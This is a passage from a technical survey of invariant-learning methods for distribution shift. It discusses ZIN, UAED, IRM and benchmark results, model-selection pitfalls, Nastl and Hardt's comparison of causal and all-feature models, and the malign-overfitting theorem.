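ZIN replaces this assumption with a recorded attribute. Its splitting function $\rho$ sees only the attribute $Z$, not the input or the label, so it can't simply sort examples by a model's mistakes. With $R$ for the average loss and $R_k$ for the loss weighted by membership in inferred environment $k$, the objective is

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\; \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\; R(w,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ R_k(w,\Phi) - R_k(w_k,\Phi) \big]$$

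Each environment gets its own classifier $w_k$, and the bracket measures how much better $w_k$ does in that environment than the shared classifier $w$. ZIN searches for the split with the largest total advantage while training $\Phi$ to remove that advantage. If $\Phi$ keeps only stable features and the attribute meets the first condition, no split gives $w_k$ an advantage.

In a simulation where a spurious correlation weakened halfway through the recording period, Lin and colleagues gave ZIN only the time of each example. ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 85.4%, compared with 57.3% for ERM and 85.5% for IRM with the true environments.

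How we divide an attribute into environments can matter as much as which attribute we choose. In a house price prediction task, IRM with one environment per decade of construction had a worst-case error of 0.68, about the same as ERM's 0.67. ZIN inferred its own split from the same construction years, and its worst-case error was 0.48.

A test on land cover supports the rule about causes and effects. Models learned to recognize types of land from satellite data outside Africa and were tested on data from Africa. ZIN scored 66.1% when it formed environments by location but 62.5% when it used climate, which directly helps predict the type of land. EIIL, which used neither attribute, scored 64.8%, only slightly below ZIN with location.

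The evidence on CelebA is more ambiguous. The task was to recognize smiles, which were correlated with gender in the data, and ZIN was not given gender. Its worst-case accuracy rose from 47.6% with one other attribute to 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM with gender-based environments. Lin and colleagues interpret this as support for using as many suitable attributes as possible. But one of the seven was high cheekbones, and smiling raises the cheeks, so it is arguably an effect of the label. The gain suggests that ZIN can work despite some violation of its conditions, or that the other attributes helped more than this one hurt.

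### Learning the environments during training

A designer who knows how the data might vary can also generate environments. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, propose a framework, UAED, that learns which generated environments to train on. It starts with a family of transformations $T_\gamma$, where $\gamma$ might be the angle by which to rotate an image or the strength of the link between colour and label. A learned distribution $\Pi_\phi$, called the policy, determines how often each $\gamma$ occurs. The objective is

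$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\gamma\sim\Pi_\phi}\big[R^{\gamma}(\theta)\big] + \eta\, P(\theta;\Pi_\phi) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\Pi_\phi \,\|\, \Pi_0)$$

where $R^\gamma$ is the loss on the transformed data and $P$ is the penalty of an existing method such as IRM. The last term keeps the policy close to a fixed starting distribution $\Pi_0$. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the model.

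| Test | Original method | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, IRM | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| Rotated MNIST, IRM | 65.8 | 94.2 |
| Waterbirds, group DRO, smaller network | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Waterbirds, group DRO, larger network | 86.0 | 87.8 |

The scores are worst-case accuracies. The largest gain was on rotated digits, where the original IRM trained on digits at 0° and 90° but the test included 45°, 135° and 180°. The adaptive version scored higher because it learned to use all the angles about equally, so it had trained on the test angles.

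On Colored MNIST, the policy converged to environments where colour disagrees with the label about 35% of the time. In these environments, colour predicts the label correctly 65% of the time and shape 75%, so ordinary training (ERM) would probably favour shape too. IRM with two hand-picked environments, where colour disagrees 20% and 80% of the time, did equally well, at 72.2%. Much of the gain may therefore come from recolouring the images rather than from the search for invariance. Running ERM on the same recoloured images would test this.

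It is also unclear how much the policy searches for difficult environments. Matymov and colleagues say it does, but the published objective selects the policy to minimise the loss and penalty. When they removed the last term, the average rate of disagreement fell from 35% to 20%, which makes colour more useful, and accuracy fell to 67.5%. Much of the method's success seems to come from the starting distribution.

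The framework guarantees that if a new mixture of environments is within a KL divergence of $\rho$ from the learned policy, the expected loss (on a scale from 0 to 1) increases by at most $\sqrt{\rho/2}$. The guarantee doesn't cover the Colored MNIST test, where colour disagrees with the label exactly 90% of the time, because a single fixed value has infinite KL divergence from the continuous distribution that the policy uses.

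UAED assumes someone has already chosen the right family of transformations, as Matymov and colleagues acknowledge. A designer who wants to vary the link between colour and label must suspect that colour is spurious and know how to change it without changing the digit. Matymov and colleagues also needed group labels for the Waterbirds validation data, because they used worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training.

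## Whether removing unstable features helps on real shifts

Most of the large gains so far come from datasets that researchers built by colouring digits, inserting tokens or pasting birds onto backgrounds. It is less clear whether these gains carry over to natural differences between hospitals, regions or years. Published scores are also hard to compare because they depend heavily on how each team chose its settings.

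### One method, two scores

IRM scored 12.9% on ten-class coloured digits in the experiments with PI, and 69.7% on the two-class version in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*. The number of classes explains little of this gap, because shape and colour agree with the label at the same rates in both tasks. On either test, a classifier that uses only colour scores 10%, and one that uses only shape scores 75%.

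A model that ignores its input scores about 50% with two classes but only 10% with ten. But IRM did use its input, including colour. It was 80.4% accurate on validation images from the ten-class training environments, where no classifier can exceed 75% without using colour.

Those validation images are the more likely cause. The ten-class study tried 21 combinations of penalty strength and schedule for IRM and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy. Colour still predicts the label in the training environments, so this method of selection favours models that use it. The oracle, which had learned to ignore colour, scored only 72.3% on the same kind of images. If one of the 21 settings had produced an equally good shape classifier, the study would have rejected it. The study also used validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, which again favours models that use colour.

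The two-class study chose its settings on images from the test environment, where a model that relies on colour does very badly. It also used test performance to choose which ranges of settings to try. Its training differed from the ten-class study's as well. It trained with ERM for 400 steps before the main part of IRM training, and it computed the IRM penalty on 25,000 images at a time. The ten-class study used batches of 50, which makes the sampling error about 22 times as large.

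So the validation rule alone can produce a score near 13%. The two scores don't show that IRM would have reached 70% on ten classes with better validation data, because the batches, networks and schedules also differed.

A common compromise is to hold out one training environment for validation. This also fails on Colored MNIST, because colour agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time in whichever environment we hold out, and so still predicts the label better than shape does. Holding out an environment helps only if the unstable feature predicts the label badly enough there.

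Choosing settings on the test environment also hides differences between methods. In the two-class study, IRM and three other methods that penalize instability scored between 69.7% and 71.6%. A network trained on greyscale images scored 72.1%, so there was almost no room for one method to outperform another.

### DomainBed and later benchmarks

The two-class study also ran IRM on natural images. IRM beat ERM by 42 points on Colored MNIST, but by only about a quarter of a point on average across the four styles of PACS, and it tied with ERM on the tissue images of Camelyon17. The study selected models using the test environment for Colored MNIST, held-out training styles for PACS, and a separate validation hospital for Camelyon17. We therefore can't tell how much of the lead disappeared because the shifts were natural and how much because model selection no longer used the test environment.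 A user facing a new hospital would also have a natural shift and be unable to select models using the test environment.

DomainBed, a benchmark from 2020, made this pattern widely known. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), report that when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many methods, including IRM and risk extrapolation, on image datasets under realistic conditions, none systematically beat ERM. TableShift, a 2023 benchmark, gave a similar result for tabular data.

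Later image benchmarks have not overturned this finding. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) compares methods on WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural shifts, and finds that most perform on par with ERM. The paper's own method beat ERM on almost all the datasets. However, most of the competing scores came from a public leaderboard, so the methods may not have been tuned equally, and tuning mattered a great deal for ERM on Camelyon17.

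In 2026, Zhou and colleagues still report that invariant methods help in some cases and not in others. They recommend checking how diverse the environments are before blaming the algorithm. A disappointing benchmark score can therefore have at least three explanations: a poor method, uninformative training environments, or a test environment where the unstable feature still predicts the label.

### Causal features against all features

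Nastl and Hardt avoided some of these difficulties by choosing the features by hand. They took 16 classification tasks on tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with several domains (their word for environments). For each task, they used published research and expert advice to sort the features by their relation to the label:

- Causal features almost certainly influence the label, and influence in the other direction is hard to argue.
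- Arguably causal features include the causal ones, plus those that plausibly influence the label or have influence in both directions.
- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the label.

In the diabetes prediction task, for example, education and former smoking are causal. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also increase weight. High blood pressure is anti-causal. The domains are racial groups.

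They then trained about 42,000 models, choosing settings using only data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, models with every feature were the most accurate, up to statistical error, in both the training domains and new ones. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and models with only the causal features came last. Accuracy also fell less from the training domains to new ones with all features than with causal ones, and this difference was significant in 7 tasks.

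A small fall in accuracy can be misleading, though. In 7 tasks, the models with only causal features often did little more than predict the more common label for everyone. Such a model's accuracy changes only when the mix of labels changes. For hospital mortality, accuracy fell less with causal features than with all features, but only because the causal model had learned almost no relationships that could fail to hold in the new setting.

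The results for anti-causal features are the most relevant to unstable features, because effects of the label are the features most often suspected of being unstable. Five tasks had anti-causal features. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new domains. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks. A feature that is harmful alone can apparently help when combined with others, and SFB also makes use of this.

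Eight tasks had enough training domains to run IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods, but none of these methods improved on ordinary models trained with the arguably causal features. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data mostly found none. Invariant causal prediction, which searches for features with a constant relation to the label, found some in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt report results for it.

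#### What the comparison leaves open

Part of the gap must come from how little information the causal sets contain:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

A model with 5 of 7,491 features would probably perform worse than a model with all of them, even if the other features were all somewhat unstable. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their conservative choice may leave out real causes. The arguably causal sets are a fairer comparison, but models using them never outperform models using all features either.

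*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) raises the more basic objection that causal and stable are different properties. Some features that do not cause the label still have a stable relation to it, and a model that uses all features benefits from them. Some features that Nastl and Hardt called causal have a relation to the label that changes between domains. Nastl and Hardt did not check stability before choosing features, so the paper argues that their results show that the assumptions behind causal generalization fail in these data, not that stable predictors generalize badly.

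I don't think the two sides are far apart on this.

 Nastl and Hardt say themselves that their findings leave the theory intact and challenge only how realistic its assumptions are.

One of their robustness checks comes closer to testing the removal of unstable features in general. For each task, they drew 500 random subsets of the features and found almost none that did significantly better in new domains than the full set. This is strong evidence for the task on childhood lead exposure, which has 7 features and so only 127 possible subsets, but very weak evidence for a task with 7,491 features, where 500 subsets are a tiny fraction of those possible.

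The exception was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Every feature subset that beat the full set left out the skill the question tests, such as rounding. That skill surely affects whether the student answers correctly, so the one feature worth dropping was a cause. A rule of keeping causes would have kept it, though comparing environments might have flagged it. Nastl and Hardt do not settle why dropping it helped.

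### When discarding a feature pays

In theory, causal predictors have the lowest worst-case error when non-causal features can change by any amount, but real changes may be much milder. Nastl and Hardt's simulations support earlier findings that causal features give the best accuracy in a new domain only after a strong shift.

Colored MNIST shows where the line falls. The two-class study tested the same kinds of model on targets with different rates of agreement between colour and label:

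| Colour agrees with label | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5 | 70.6 |
| 80% | 79.7 | 70.4 |
| 60% | 61.4 | 69.9 |
| 40% | 43.5 | 70.1 |
| 0% | 7.6 | 69.4 |

ERM's accuracy rises and falls with the colour's reliability, while IRM's stays at about 70%. Colour is equally unstable in every row, but discarding it lowers accuracy by 9 points when colour agrees with the label 80% of the time and raises it by 27 points when colour agrees 40% of the time. Discarding colour helps once it is less reliable than the classifier that replaces it.

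If a classifier will be used in many places, it also matters how many of them are bad. Suppose shape is right 75% of the time everywhere, while colour is right 85% of the time in most places but only 10% in the bad ones. Colour then has the higher average accuracy unless more than about 13% of places are bad. If the aim is to do well in the worst place, shape is the better choice even if only one place is bad.

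This gives a reason to doubt that benchmarks such as DomainBed and TableShift can settle whether removing unstable features helps. Removing a feature improves the benchmark score only if the test environment lies beyond the break-even point. If the correlation only weakens a little, the best model still uses the feature, and a method that correctly finds and removes it scores worse. One sign of this problem is that the models with the highest accuracy in the training environments also have the highest accuracy in the test environment. On the ten-class digits, ERM is more accurate than PI on validation images but far less accurate at test. In Nastl and Hardt's tasks, models that use all features are the most accurate in both the training and test environments.

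However, this objection can become circular, because removal will always look good if we count only the benchmarks where it helps. If no shift in a set of natural shifts passes the break-even point, that is also evidence that shifts that do pass it may be uncommon, at least in the kinds of data people have collected. Nastl and Hardt therefore put the burden on supporters of causal methods to produce real datasets where these methods succeed. Their candidates include predictions of hospital mortality after a change in the clinical information system, and pictures of wild animals, for which Salaudeen and Koyejo reported promising results in 2024.

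They also suggest that using all features may succeed because every domain is a reweighting of the others, with no weight equal to zero, so that the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true when the weights depend only on the inputs, but it can fail when they also depend on the label. For example, the test environment of Colored MNIST contains the same combinations of shape, colour and label as the training environments, but in different proportions, and its best classifier is quite different. A practitioner would need to know which kind of reweighting to expect, and may not be able to tell from unlabelled inputs alone.

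### Models that fit their training data perfectly

Even when removing unstable features would help, large models may be unable to learn to do it, because they often have enough parameters to classify every training example correctly, which is called interpolation. Interpolation tends to do little harm on ordinary test data, but Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that it can make invariance impossible to learn.

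They use a linear model with two training environments. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has $d$ dimensions:

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c + y\theta\mu_s,\; \sigma^2 I)$$

The vector $\mu_c$ is the stable signal, and the orthogonal vector $\mu_s$ is the unstable one. The number $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1 and sets the strength and sign of the unstable signal in each environment. A classifier's robust error is its error at the worst possible $\theta$.

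Their Theorem 1 takes $\theta = 1$ in the first environment and allows a range of values in the second. It says that for any two sample sizes above 65, there are signal strengths and a number of dimensions for which three things hold, each with probability at least 99%:

- A two-stage algorithm that does not insist on interpolation has a robust error as small as we like.
- A simple average of the training data interpolates.
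- Any learned classifier that interpolates by more than a chosen small margin has a robust error of at least 50%.

The third result covers every learning rule, including those that know which environment each example came from. The classifier that uses only $\mu_c$ is invariant and fits every training example, but no algorithm can reliably pick it out from the many others that also fit.

#### Why fitting every example does harm

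A calculation with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Each environment has 100 training examples in $d = 10^6$ dimensions, with $\sigma^2 = 1/d$, so the noise in each example has a squared length of about 1. The squared lengths of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are 0.001 and 0.004, and $\theta$ is 1 in environment 1 and 0.5 in environment 2.

Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the averages of $yx$ in the two environments. Apart from noise, $w_1$ is $\mu_c + \mu_s$ and $w_2$ is $\mu_c + 0.5\mu_s$. The combination $2w_2 - w_1$ therefore cancels the unstable signal, and the plain average $(w_1+w_2)/2$ keeps it. The table gives the typical value of $y$ times the classifier's output, which is positive when the classification is right:

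| Examples | $2w_2 - w_1$ | $(w_1 + w_2)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Training, environment 1 | −0.009 | +0.009 |
| Training, environment 2 | +0.021 | +0.0075 |
| New, $\theta = 1$ | +0.001 | +0.004 |
| New, $\theta = -1$ | +0.001 | −0.002 |

The invariant combination correctly classifies nearly all new examples, whatever $\theta$ is, but misclassifies the training examples from environment 1, because each of them contributed its own noise to $w_1$, which the combination subtracts. In so many dimensions, an example's own noise outweighs both signals. A classifier therefore has to give an example a positive weight, or very nearly so, to get it right, but cancelling $\mu_s$ requires negative weights on environment 1. The plain average fits all 200 training examples but fails on almost every new example when the unstable signal reverses.

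#### The two stages

The remedy is to stop requiring a perfect fit. In the example, a first stage can compute $w_1$ and $w_2$ as above. A second stage then uses fresh examples from the same two environments to find a combination of $w_1$ and $w_2$ with the same average score in both. On these examples, $w_1$ averages 0.005 in environment 1 and 0.003 in environment 2, while $w_2$ averages 0.003 and 0.002. The combination $2w_2 - w_1$ averages 0.001 in both.

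The fresh examples are essential because, on its own training examples, $w_1$ would average 0.015 instead of 0.005. The second stage also chooses only two weights, so it can fit little noise.

Wald and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated data and Waterbirds. Their simulations show that several popular methods for removing spurious features interpolate when there are many more dimensions than examples. This result fits the earlier finding that group DRO worked on Waterbirds only with a strong penalty on large weights.

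It is unclear how far the theorem applies in practice. It proves that bad cases exist, and it assumes that the signals point in random directions that the algorithm doesn't know beforehand, whereas a pretrained network may already separate birds from backgrounds to some degree. The theorem also requires more dimensions than examples. Training only a new output layer on Waterbirds doesn't meet this condition, because the layer has 2,048 features and there are 4,795 training images. Training the whole network may meet it.

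### Large pretrained models

Few published tests compare recorded environments to find spurious features in large pretrained models, and the closest ones again show larger gains on artificial shifts than on natural ones. Gains were large on the shortcuts that Grunenwald and colleagues planted in text, and for ISR-Mean on CLIP features with the pasted backgrounds of Waterbirds as environments. Vanchhay and colleagues gained almost nothing with five real hospitals, but their correction is cruder than IRM or ISR, so their result doesn't show that those methods would fail.

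Pretraining may reduce the benefit of removing unstable features. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* notes that a well-tuned ERM model is hard to beat on real data, particularly when the network is pretrained and the shift is not severe.

Tests on reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones, are even harder to find. A suitable test would need human preferences from several sources, with a feature such as answer length mattering more in some than in others, and a target where longer answers are not better. Even then, a difference between sources would not prove that length is spurious, because some groups may really want longer answers.
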